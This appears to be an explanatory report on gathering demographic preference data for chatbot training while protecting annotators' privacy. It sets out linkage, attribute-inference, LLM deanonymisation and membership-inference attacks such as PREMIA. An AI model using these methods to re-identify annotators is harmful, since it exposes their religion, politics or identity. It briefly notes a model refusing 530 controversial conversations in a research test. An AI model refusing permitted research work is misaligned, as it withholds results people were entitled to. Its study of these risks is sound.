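# Collecting human preference data by demographic group while protecting annotators' privacy

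## Group-labelled preference data and the tools for protecting it

Group-labelled preference data are records that pair a person's judgements of AI answers with facts about that person, such as age, ethnicity, religion or politics. Companies and universities collect them because training on human judgements shapes much of a chatbot's behaviour, and people from different groups sometimes judge differently. Checking directly whether a model serves a religious minority as well as it serves everyone else requires these personal facts. But a leak can expose somebody's religion or tie a named person to an opinion on abortion. Privacy researchers use the term "sensitive attributes" for facts like these, whose exposure can harm a person.

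Survey statisticians were already working on how to protect respondents' privacy in the 1960s. The tools now available range from adding random noise to answers to splitting the data between organisations that cannot read each other's share. Most of these tools reduce accuracy somewhat, and the loss tends to be largest for the small groups whose preferences the data were meant to reveal.

### From comparisons to a reward model

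Most preference data consist of comparisons. An annotator, who may be a paid worker, a survey respondent or an ordinary user, reads a prompt and two answers from a language model and marks the better one. This mark is called the preference label. The developer uses many of these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

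Training a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, take as the starting point for their work on private training. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

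Here σ is the logistic function, and the probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training picks the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. If n people judge one pair of answers, A and B, and k of them choose A, the log-probability of their labels is k·log σ(d) + (n − k)·log(1 − σ(d)), where d = r(A) − r(B). Its derivative with respect to d is k − n·σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = k/n. So the trained scores reproduce the share of all annotators who chose A, and the formula does not depend on who those annotators were.

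A hypothetical study shows how this affects a minority. In it, 20,000 annotators each compare answers A and B once. The minority is 5% of the annotators and prefers A 70% of the time, while everyone else prefers A 40% of the time.

| | Annotators | Chose A | Share | Reward difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small group | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | +0.85 |
| Everyone else | 19,000 | 7,600 | 40% | −0.41 |
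| Pooled | 20,000 | 8,300 | 41.5% | −0.34 |

The pooled figure of 41.5% is close to the majority's 40%, and the pooled reward has the wrong sign for the small group. Even if all 1,000 people in that group had chosen A, the pooled share would have risen only to 43%, still favouring B. The next training step can widen the gap, because a language model trained for high scores will lean towards B for everybody, including the 8,300 people who preferred A. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, using a method called direct preference optimisation. This method uses the same logistic formula, so pooling has the same effect.

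A developer who has recorded group membership can see the 70% and fit separate scores for the group, or at least test how well the pooled model works for it.

### What real datasets hold

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid research tasks. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They filled in a survey and then had conversations with language models, ideally six each: two on anything they liked, two on something tied to their values and two on something controversial in their own community. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". These ratings are easy to convert into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one.

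The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), is larger than PRISM. It contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and the most active completed 249.

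| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Published attributes | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics, country |
| Form of ethnicity | Participant's own words, plus broad categories | Fixed categories that differ by country |
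| Published free text | Self-description, instructions for an ideal AI, prompts, feedback on conversations | Prompts, explanations of many choices |

Both releases replace names with an ID that links all of one person's records. In PRISM, the ID connects every rating to a full survey profile, in which participants described their ethnicity in 264 distinct ways and their religion in 137. They could answer "Prefer not to say" to any demographic question, and 86 did so for ethnicity. Community Alignment's profiles are less detailed (for France, the ethnicity field distinguishes only immigrants from non-immigrants), but they include political orientation, and each ID links many more judgements.

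Kirk and colleagues obtained consent for public release, gave participants 14 days to withdraw their data, and forbade users of the dataset to re-identify anyone. They also ran software that looks for phone numbers and email addresses, then read the 167 participant-written passages it flagged and found no real personal details in them. Such a scan cannot detect when a rare combination of birthplace, religion and marital status identifies someone. The team acknowledges that a risk of deanonymisation remains, in conversations that touch on abortion, workplace disputes and intimate relationships.

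The PRISM ratings also show the pooling problem in real data. Kirk and colleagues let randomly drawn panels of American participants pick their favourite model, then measured how well that model suited other people. Panels of 100 white participants seemed to pick better models for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size. But the all-white panels' choices were worse for non-white participants, which the population average alone doesn't show.

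It is less clear how much group labels add in practice. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to compare models blind. A model trained to adapt to each person's earlier ratings beat a generic model, but was only marginally better than one trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. One explanation the team offers is that people with different tastes tend to ask different things, so a model trained on pooled ratings can pick up some of a person's taste from the prompt. This is a serious argument for simply recruiting a diverse crowd and pooling their ratings. However, the result is an average over 530 people, which could hide a poor result for a few dozen of them, and the prompt can't reveal these differences in taste when different groups ask the same question, as in the invented study.

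Group labels are also of little use if the two answers offered barely differ. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the ordinary way, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer that leaned towards traditional values, or none that put security ahead of self-expression. Annotators who wanted such an answer could not choose it, and later analysis of their demographics could not recover the preference. Community Alignment addressed this by having one model write several deliberately different answers at once.

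### Differential privacy

Deleting names still leaves annotators exposed to two kinds of attack. Attribute inference means working out a person's sensitive attribute from other data about them or from a model. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what an attacker can learn from one person's data, whatever method the attacker uses. A computation with this guarantee should give nearly the same results if one person's data were different.

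Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one protected unit, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy, and at ε = 0 (with δ also 0) the output does not depend on the data. The number δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the e^ε limit.

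Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a given annotator chose A. With δ = 0, an output released at ε = 1 can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 73%. At ε = 5 the limit is 99.3%, which offers hardly any protection. Privacy budgets add up, so two releases at ε = 1 from the same data have a combined ε of 2. Later processing of a private output does not weaken the guarantee, provided it does not use the original data again.

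The guarantee covers what a person contributed, but not what is true of their group. If a study establishes that 70% of a group prefers A, an observer can make a decent guess about any member's preference, even if that member never took part.

Under central differential privacy, a trusted holder has the true data and adds noise only to what it publishes or trains. The standard training method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can change the model at each step and adds noise to the sum of those changes. Under local differential privacy, noise is added to each person's answer before the collector receives it, so nobody has to trust the collector. This is less accurate because the noise in 20,000 separate answers adds up, whereas a central holder could add noise once. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the extra error in a reward model is inversely proportional to the square root of the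 number of labels in the local form, and to the number itself in the central form. Ten times the data therefore cuts the privacy error about threefold in the local form and tenfold in the central form.

**What the guarantee covers.** The inequality protects whatever the "one protected unit" is, and here the choice makes an enormous difference.

- *One label.* Label differential privacy protects the preference label alone and treats the prompt and the answers as public. Chowdhury and colleagues justify this on the ground that prompts usually come from existing public collections. That fits PRISM badly, since participants wrote their own prompts. It fits Community Alignment only in part: annotators there wrote the opening prompt in 27,961 of 90,256 conversations and every prompt after the first turn. The attributes are not part of the label either, so a dataset could satisfy the definition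 while listing every annotator's religion.
- *One record.* This covers a whole entry: prompt, answers, label and any attributes the collector stores with them. It falls short when one person supplies many entries.
- *One person.* User-level differential privacy covers everything an individual contributed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define it for preference data, along with a version that covers all of a person's labels but not their prompts.

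If each label has a guarantee of ε = 1, the general guarantee for an annotator with 67 labels, the median in Community Alignment, is only ε = 67, which offers no meaningful protection. In the invented study each person makes only one comparison, so protecting a record also protects the person. This simplification makes every method tested in the study look better than it would with repeat annotators.

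### Randomised response and two ways of keeping data apart

Randomised response is the simplest private mechanism. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects, and a common version needs only a coin. An annotator chooses between A and B, then flips the coin in private. On heads, they report their true choice. On tails, they flip again and report A for heads and B for tails, regardless of their true choice. The report matches the true choice three times in four on average, and an annotator can always say that the coin determined their report.

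A true report is three times as likely as a false one, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. For any other ε, the annotator reports the true label with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1.

No single report can be trusted now, but the totals are still informative. If the true share for A is p, the expected share of A reports is 1/4 + p/2. In the invented study, the small group would report A about 60% of the time and everyone else about 45%, which shrinks the gap from 30 points to 15. The collector can reverse the shrinkage by doubling the reported share and subtracting a half, but this also doubles the random error.

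Repeat annotators are also a problem for this method. As Zhang, Lei and colleagues explain, giving someone with 67 labels a total budget of ε = 1 means giving each label 1/67. The chance of a true report then falls to 50.4%, almost a coin flip, and the error in the resulting reward model grows rather than shrinks as each person contributes more labels.

In federated learning, the comparisons stay with their holders, which might be annotators' phones or several survey firms, and each holder sends a server only model updates or scores. The updates can still reveal information about the data, so federated systems often add differential privacy.

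Secure computation uses cryptography to let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. For example, an annotator might split a vote of 0 or 1 into two random-looking numbers that add up to it and send one to each of two servers. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the count can be recovered only by adding the two totals. The result is exact, so if a group has only one annotator, the group's count reveals that annotator's vote.

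### Small groups offer small crowds

All the noise-based methods have to add enough noise to mask the difference one person makes to a result, and that difference is larger in a smaller group. In the invented study, one annotator who switches from B to A moves the pooled share by 0.005 percentage points but the small group's share by 0.1 points, twenty times as much. Noise that would be negligible in the pooled share can therefore be plainly visible in the group's.

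A group of 1,000 is also large compared with those in current datasets. PRISM has 31 Muslim participants, 14 labelled "Middle Eastern / Arab" and 8 labelled "Indigenous / First Peoples". In the group of 8, one person can shift the average by up to an eighth of the scale, so enough noise to hide that person's influence would also hide most differences a researcher could hope to find. Community Alignment has 703 Brazilian annotators, of whom 0.3%, or about two people, are Indigenous.

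Results for small groups are less accurate even before anyone adds noise, so they have less accuracy to lose. The invented group's 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone, compared with less than 0.4 for everyone else's 40%. Finer breakdowns are less accurate still, because dividing the group's 1,000 people evenly across five countries and four age bands leaves only 50 in each cell, and one person's answer then moves the cell's result by two points.

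Merging demographic categories makes individual annotators harder to identify, but it can defeat the purpose of labelling them by group. In some of their analyses, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues put Indigenous and Middle Eastern participants together under "Other", and they concede that such a category has little real-world meaning. Its average preference may not describe any of its members.

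## How an annotator's attributes leak

Several parties handle preference data between an annotator's click and a finished chatbot, and they don't all see the same parts of it. A threat model sets out who might learn something they shouldn't and what information they could use to do it. It includes more than criminals, because a curious employee or a court that orders a company to hand over its records can read the same file as a thief with a copy of the database.

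| Who | What they hold | What they might learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collector | Choices, prompts, survey answers, often a worker ID | Every attribute it asks for, and others it can infer |
| Crowdwork platform | Name, email, bank details, screening answers, list of studies joined | A sensitive attribute, if a study admits only one group |
| Recipient of the dataset | Choices, text and attributes under a replacement ID | Who an annotator is, and attributes the annotator withheld |
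| User of the trained model | The model's answers, or the whole model if its weights are public | Whether a particular comparison was in the training data |
| Server in federated training | Model updates or scores from each holder | Something about the comparisons behind each update |

Recipients are the hardest to guard against, because nobody can recall a dataset once people have downloaded it. They also have a legitimate reason to want the data. Because of the pooling problem, *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urged dataset makers to publish each annotator's labels separately, preferably without names, and to add demographic information where they can do so responsibly. Following this advice gives everyone who downloads the dataset most of what the attacks below require.

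### Linkage

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, assigns each worker a fixed 14-character ID and passes it to the researcher with every completed task. These IDs are not anonymous, as Shmueli, Fell and colleagues explain in *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021). Each ID belongs to an account that holds the worker's name, email address and bank details. Amazon also used the same ID for that person's account on its other sites, so a web search for it could turn up the worker's product reviews, which could reveal who the worker was. Many researchers have nevertheless treated the IDs as anonymous, and one team printed its workers' IDs in a figure.

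The collector can easily hide a worker's original ID by replacing it with a random one that nobody can map back. But the random ID still links that worker's records, as in PRISM and Community Alignment, so an attacker who matches one record to a person also gets that person's other records.

The attributes themselves can identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that the combination of zip code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of Americans. A preference dataset would rarely publish a birth date or zip code, but it may well publish more than three attributes. In the invented study, splitting the small group by five countries and four age bands leaves an average of 50 people per cell. Adding two gender categories and five levels of education reduces that to 5, and adding five kinds of employment reduces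 it to 1. The same 1,000 cells hold an average of 19 people each from the majority. Real people aren't spread evenly across cells, so some would be alone in theirs well before employment is added, and others would still share one afterwards.

An annotator whose profile is unique in the dataset is most at risk from people who already know something about them. A colleague who has heard that the annotator took part needs only a few facts to find the right row. A stranger searching for a match can easily pick the wrong person, because thousands of people outside the study may share the same profile.

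There is indirect evidence that a combination of demographic attributes can identify an annotator. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained models to predict how individual annotators would label a text, with or without the annotator's age, gender, race and education. The attributes improved predictions a great deal for annotators with a unique combination, and hardly at all for those with a common one. So the models mostly used the attributes to recognise individuals and learned little from them about groups, which is a problem both for privacy and for studying group preferences.

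A pattern of choices can also identify a person. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films per person. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, also found that a few ratings can be enough to re-identify a user, and that the attack works better when the attacker knows more ratings. This kind of attack is less of a threat to annotators, at least for now. People post film reviews under their own names, but hardly anyone publishes which chatbot answers they liked, so there is usually nothing to match against.

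### Inference from choices alone

Research on recommender systems, the software that recommends films or products, suggests that annotators' demographic attributes may be revealed even if a collector asks no demographic questions and stores only which answers people preferred.

*AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) describes how Weinsberg and colleagues predicted gender from film ratings. The attacker writes each user's ratings as a row of numbers, one per film, with a zero for every film the user didn't rate. The attacker then trains a standard classifier, such as logistic regression, on users who have disclosed their gender and applies it to users who haven't. Other researchers have inferred gender, sexual orientation and political views from the pages people like on Facebook, and Jia and Gong inferred the city a user lived in from app ratings.

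The attacker's only real difficulty is finding people who have disclosed the attribute, and a group-labelled dataset supplies them. An attacker could train a classifier on the records of the 1,414 PRISM participants who stated their ethnicity, then use it to guess the ethnicity of the 86 who did not. The classifier's accuracy is unknown, but refusing to answer clearly protects a person less when nearly everyone else has answered.

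Deleting the demographic columns before training may not help either. Many recommender models summarise each user's taste as a list of numbers called an embedding. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *RAID* that embeddings can encode gender and other private attributes even when the training data contain none. Similarly, *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) reports that embeddings learned only from annotators' labels fell into clusters with different demographic make-up. A personalised reward model that stores a representation of each annotator's taste could therefore retain rough information about the attributes its developer deleted.

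Harmless-looking survey questions carry the same risk. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) successfully predicted individual ratings using survey answers instead of demographic data. It then found that those answers predicted annotators' demographics substantially better than chance, especially race and gender.

No published study seems to have measured how well choices between language-model answers, on their own, reveal an annotator's attributes. The evidence comes from data on films, apps, page likes and toxicity labels. Film viewers decide what to watch, so even the films they haven't watched are informative. Annotators should be harder to profile because they mostly judge what they are given. But a comparison of two answers about abortion or immigration probably reveals more about a person's politics than a rating of a comedy does.

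### How quickly choices add up

The invented study allows an exact calculation. Before seeing any answers, an attacker gives each annotator a 5% chance of belonging to the small group, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Members choose A 70% of the time and others 40%, so a choice of A multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. A choice of B multiplies them by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. After a answers of A and b answers of B,

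odds of membership = 0.053 × 1.75^a × 0.5^b.

One answer of A raises the probability only from 5% to 8%. But suppose each annotator answers ten such questions, all with the same gap between the groups.

| Ten answers | Odds multiplied by | Chance of belonging to the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 A | 269 | 93% |
| 8 A, 2 B | 22 | 54% |
| 7 A, 3 B | 6.3 | 25% |
| 4 A, 6 B | 0.15 | 0.8% |

An annotator who answers A ten times in a row is very likely a member of the group, but only about 28 of the 1,000 members and 2 of the 19,000 others would do so. A typical member answers A seven times, which raises the attacker's estimate from 5% to 25%. A guess that such an annotator is a member would still be wrong three times in four.

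That soon changes as an annotator answers more questions. A member who gives the usual seven A answers for every three B answers passes 50% after about 16 questions and 95% after about 32. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons.

The size of the gap matters even more than the number of questions. If members chose A 45% of the time instead of 70%, a typical member would have to answer roughly 570 questions to reach 50%, because the information in each answer shrinks with about the square of the gap. Most real prompts are requests for recipes or help with an email, and on those the gap between groups may well be zero. So the risk comes from a small number of divisive questions, which are also the ones a developer most wants to break down by group.

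This arithmetic assumes that an annotator's answers are independent once group membership is known, but they often aren't. Somebody who dislikes long replies may choose the shorter one ten times running, for reasons unrelated to the group. If all ten questions are really the same question, ten answers of A count only once, and the estimate stays at 8%. An attacker who ignores this will be far too confident, which harms the people misidentified. The attacker also has to know the 70% and 40% figures, which the study's published results would supply.

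By the same calculation, a collector who applies randomised response to group membership at ε = 1 but publishes dozens of divisive choices beside it has protected very little. A randomised report of "member" multiplies the odds of membership by at most e, or 2.72. Two unprotected answers of A multiply them by 1.75² = 3.06, and so reveal more than the report does. Two answers of A is a favourable case for the attacker, since one A and one B cancel almost exactly. If we average the change in log-odds over the answers that members really give, it takes three unprotected answers to outweigh the randomised report.

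### Inference from what people write

Annotators usually reveal more about themselves when they write text than when they choose between responses. Shmueli and colleagues rate the risk of exposing sensitive information as medium when workers evaluate text and high when they produce it. PRISM and Community Alignment asked annotators to do both.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) tested how well nine language models could infer eight attributes, including age, sex, income and place of birth, from comments on 520 Reddit profiles. Accuracy reached about 85% on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In one example, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 named Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre. Software that removes names and addresses does not remove clues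 like this.

The 85% figure somewhat overstates how well the models infer attributes. The researchers established the true attributes by reading the profiles themselves, so the test covered only facts that a careful human had already found in the text. Reported accuracy also varies a lot with the model and the data. *Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports around 50% for open-source models before any defence.

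Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, could check a model's guesses against more reliable data, because participants reported their own age, gender and country. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message in which their filter found an explicit statement about the writer's identity, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to guess the three attributes from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses by weighted F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

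| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The errors followed stereotypes. The model associated technical questions with men and fluent English with Americans. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It also missed nearly half of the Pakistani users, but 98% of its "Pakistan" answers were correct. The model can therefore misdescribe some members of a less expected group and expose the others with near certainty, and an average score hides both problems.

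*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study for preference data, and its results are more reassuring. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6, a large open model, one PRISM conversation at a time and asked it for seven attributes of the participant. Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender (59 against 50, on an F1 scale of 0 to 100) and English proficiency (70 against 59). It scored 59 against 60 for religion and 68 against 73 for ethnicity. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two smaller models, and these generally did slightly better than chance.

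This test probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Kimi ran with its reasoning mode off and saw one conversation at a time, although PRISM's IDs link about five per participant. It also refused to answer for 530 of the 8,011 conversations, generally those on controversial topics, which may be among the most revealing. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Black participants and men talked more about religion, and that women and non-binary participants talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity. The study of ChatGPT histories used far more text, averaging around a thousand messages per history. The risk for an annotator with a few linked conversations falls somewhere between the results of the two studies, but nobody has measured it.

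Text can also reveal a writer's name. Lermen and colleagues took interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which the AI company Anthropic had published in partly redacted form, and gave profiles drawn from them to a language-model agent with web access. Of the 33 scientists whose interviews mentioned past research, the agent correctly identified 9, named the wrong person for 2 and gave no answer for 22, though the team had to check the matches by hand and is not certain of them. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 across the team's experiments. Scientists are easy to identify because they publish under their own names, and most annotators leave less public information about themselves. But a PRISM participant who describes an unusual job in an unusual place gives a similar kind of clue.

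### Membership inference against the trained model

If a company keeps its dataset private and releases only the model, the model may still reveal information about the comparisons used to train it. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called PREMIA to test this.

The attacker already has a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, and wants to know whether this comparison was in the training data. PREMIA looks at how much training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. It needs a reference model for this, ideally the version from just before preference training, and computes

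score = π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) − π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x),

where π is the probability under the trained model and π_ref the probability under the reference model. A high score means that training has pushed the two answers unusually far apart, as one would expect if the model had studied this very pair.

Feng and colleagues compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) with training through a separate reward model, which usually relies on proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The results below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a random comparison from the training data scores higher than a random one from outside it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

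| Model and data | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, Stack Exchange answers | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, Stack Exchange answers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, IMDB film reviews | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B, IMDB film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B, IMDB film reviews | 0.50 | 0.51 |

DPO leaks far more than PPO on the Stack Exchange data because, with PPO, the released model trains only on the reward model's scores for its own new answers, never on the recorded pairs. The film-review task only requires a positive tone. Mistral-7B could tell the preferred review from the rejected one more than 90% of the time within the first fifth of a pass through the data, so it had little need to memorise examples. PPO also gave better answers than DPO on Stack Exchange, at least by the reward model's own scores.

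The attacker must be able to read the probability the model gives to a whole answer. A chat window doesn't show this, so in practice the attack mostly requires a model with public weights. It doesn't require the exact reference model, since using a sibling of a different size still gave 0.86 to 0.88 on Stack Exchange. The figure of 0.52 for PPO comes from attacks on the finished language models. Feng and colleagues did not attack the reward models, which train directly on the comparisons, so a developer who also publishes the reward model shouldn't count on that figure.

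None of these comparisons came from annotators with demographic profiles. Stack Exchange preferences come from vote counts, and the IMDB pairs favour positive sentiment. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeated this kind of attack on models trained with DPO on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. It found that differentially private fine-tuning did not suppress the attack sufficiently. A related attack in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) is meant to recover which answer the annotator preferred, although a correct guess is weak evidence of a leak when anyone could have predicted the preference from the text.

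Membership inference reveals that a record was used to train a model, but it doesn't identify who produced the record. For most annotators this leak would be minor, because an attacker who holds the full comparison already knows nearly everything in it. The leak becomes serious when everyone in the training data shares a sensitive attribute. Suppose a developer trains a separate model on comparisons from the small group in the invented study. If an attacker can link a comparison to a named person and then show that it was used to train that model, the attacker learns that the person belongs to that group.

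## Deciding which attributes to ask for, and on what terms

The surest way to avoid leaking an attribute is not to ask for it. Others may still infer it from an annotator's choices or writing, but there will be no record of it to steal. Each demographic question therefore needs a reason, and the obvious one is evidence that the groups it distinguishes have different preferences.

### Which attributes make a difference

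Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, looked for such differences with HUMAINE, a project that ranks chatbots by the preferences of different groups. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific to compare 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three turns, they picked the better model or called a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. The team recruited for 22 groups, each defined by country and one of age band, ethnicity or politics, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each group.

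A participant may be 60, Black and a Conservative voter, so a simple average for any one group mixes the effects of all three attributes. To separate them, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model. For a given participant, the advantage of model i over model j is

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3,

where θ is a model's overall skill and u is the sum of its adjustments for the participant's age band, ethnicity and politics. The method pulls these adjustments towards zero where the data offer little support for them. This prevents wild estimates for small groups, but it can also understate a real difference.

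Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in preference could move one of them several places. This inflates all three figures but probably doesn't explain why the one for age is the largest. A bigger limitation is that participants chose their own topics, and 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information. Politics might matter much more in a dataset built around divisive prompts. HUMAINE also left out gender, education and income. All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in demographic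 recruitment.

### Group averages and individual people

*Beyond Demographics* gives a reason to doubt that attributes are worth collecting. Its five American datasets contain 147,297 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. In the hardest test, models had to predict ratings by people whose other ratings they had never seen, and adding each person's attributes to the text barely improved the predictions. When the models had already seen other ratings by the same people, an arbitrary ID number for each person helped far more than attributes did, and adding attributes to the ID gave almost no further improvement.

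This is compatible with HUMAINE's result, because group averages can differ even when individuals within each group vary widely. In the invented study, the averages are 30 points apart, but group membership explains less than 2% of the variance in individual choices.

| | Guessing without group labels | Guessing with group labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct for the 1,000 members | 30% | 70% |
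| Correct for the 19,000 others | 60% | 60% |
| Correct overall | 58.5% | 60.5% |

The labels raise overall accuracy by only two points, but for the small group they turn a model that is usually wrong into one that is usually right. *Beyond Demographics* scored its models on all the test annotators together, and its test of safety ratings had only 25 unseen people, so a group making up 5% of them would be about one person. The result is good evidence against using demographics to predict individuals' ratings, but it provides little evidence about whether a small group's average differs from everyone else's.

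Other studies differ on how much attributes help with prediction. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier research in which differences between individual annotators often exceeded differences between groups. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), a model designed to use demographic information outperformed the other models tested for every demographic group on a toxicity dataset. Its annotators were the most diverse of any dataset in the study, and they often disagreed. Attributes may therefore help more on contested material than on ordinary text.

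Whether to ask for an attribute depends partly on what the data is for. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes social groups as useful for auditing but says they may be weak proxies for what an individual prefers. To personalise a chatbot, a developer would do better to ask people for more comparisons than to ask for their religion. Auditing the chatbot does require asking about religion, but not asking everybody. In the invented study, asking a random quarter of the annotators would identify about 250 members of the small group. The standard error of the group's 70% would rise from 1.4 points to 2.9, but about 750 members would not have to disclose anything.

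### Less intrusive alternatives

A collector might be able to replace some demographic questions with questions about habits and opinions. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a model to predict how offensive each annotator would find an online comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. The annotators had given demographic details and answered a short survey about which kinds of websites they used, whether they had seen or been the target of toxic comments, and whether they thought such comments were a problem.

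| Information given to the model | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey | 0.69 |

The survey worked as well as the demographic questions, but combining the two worked better than either alone, so the survey didn't capture everything the demographic questions did. Fleisig and colleagues also looked for a shorter list of questions and found that race, social media use and opinion on toxic comments together matched the full demographic profile, with an error of 0.79.

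Habit questions can also give away race and gender, as the research on toxicity ratings found. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, more than 91% of the distinct combinations of survey and demographic answers belonged to just one annotator. They divided the data by comment, so the same person could appear in both training and testing, and some of the improvement may come from recognising individuals. (Against this, adding an explicit ID made their model slightly worse.)

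The main loss is that a habit question can't establish who belongs to a group. Suppose 60% of the small group use a certain website, compared with 20% of everyone else. The site's users would then include 600 members and 3,800 others. If using the site isn't otherwise related to preferences, 44.1% of its users would choose A, against 40.8% of non-users. The 30-point gap between the groups would shrink to about 3 points, and a developer who saw only the smaller gap couldn't tell that one group strongly prefers A.

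**Coarser categories** still record a person's group, but less precisely. Sometimes this loses very little useful information. HUMAINE found its largest differences using only three age bands (18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over), so a collector rarely needs a birth date. Merging ethnic or religious categories can lose much more. If a collector merged the small group with 3,000 people who choose A 40% of the time, as the majority does, the combined category would choose A 47.5% of the time and appear to prefer B.

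**Clusters learned from preferences** require no demographic questions. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups people by their choices between robot behaviours. It repeatedly assigns people to clusters and retrains each cluster's reward model on its members' pooled choices, so people who gave little feedback benefit from the feedback of others with similar taste. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few shared reward functions and a set of weights for each annotator, so one person's reward might be 70% of one function and 30% of another. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also learns several reward models, without explicit clusters or demographic labels.

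All of this requires several comparisons per person. If each person makes only one, as in the invented study, the only possible clusters are the people who chose A and the people who chose B. The A cluster would have 8,300 people, of whom 700, or 8%, come from the small group. More comparisons would produce better clusters, but these would reflect whatever divides annotators most, which might be a preference for short replies, so a developer could serve every cluster well and still not know how the model treats Muslims or people over 70.

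*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests that developers keep social labels for auditing and learn the remaining variation within each group from people's choices. This compromise seems sensible, but someone still has to supply the labels.

### What European law allows

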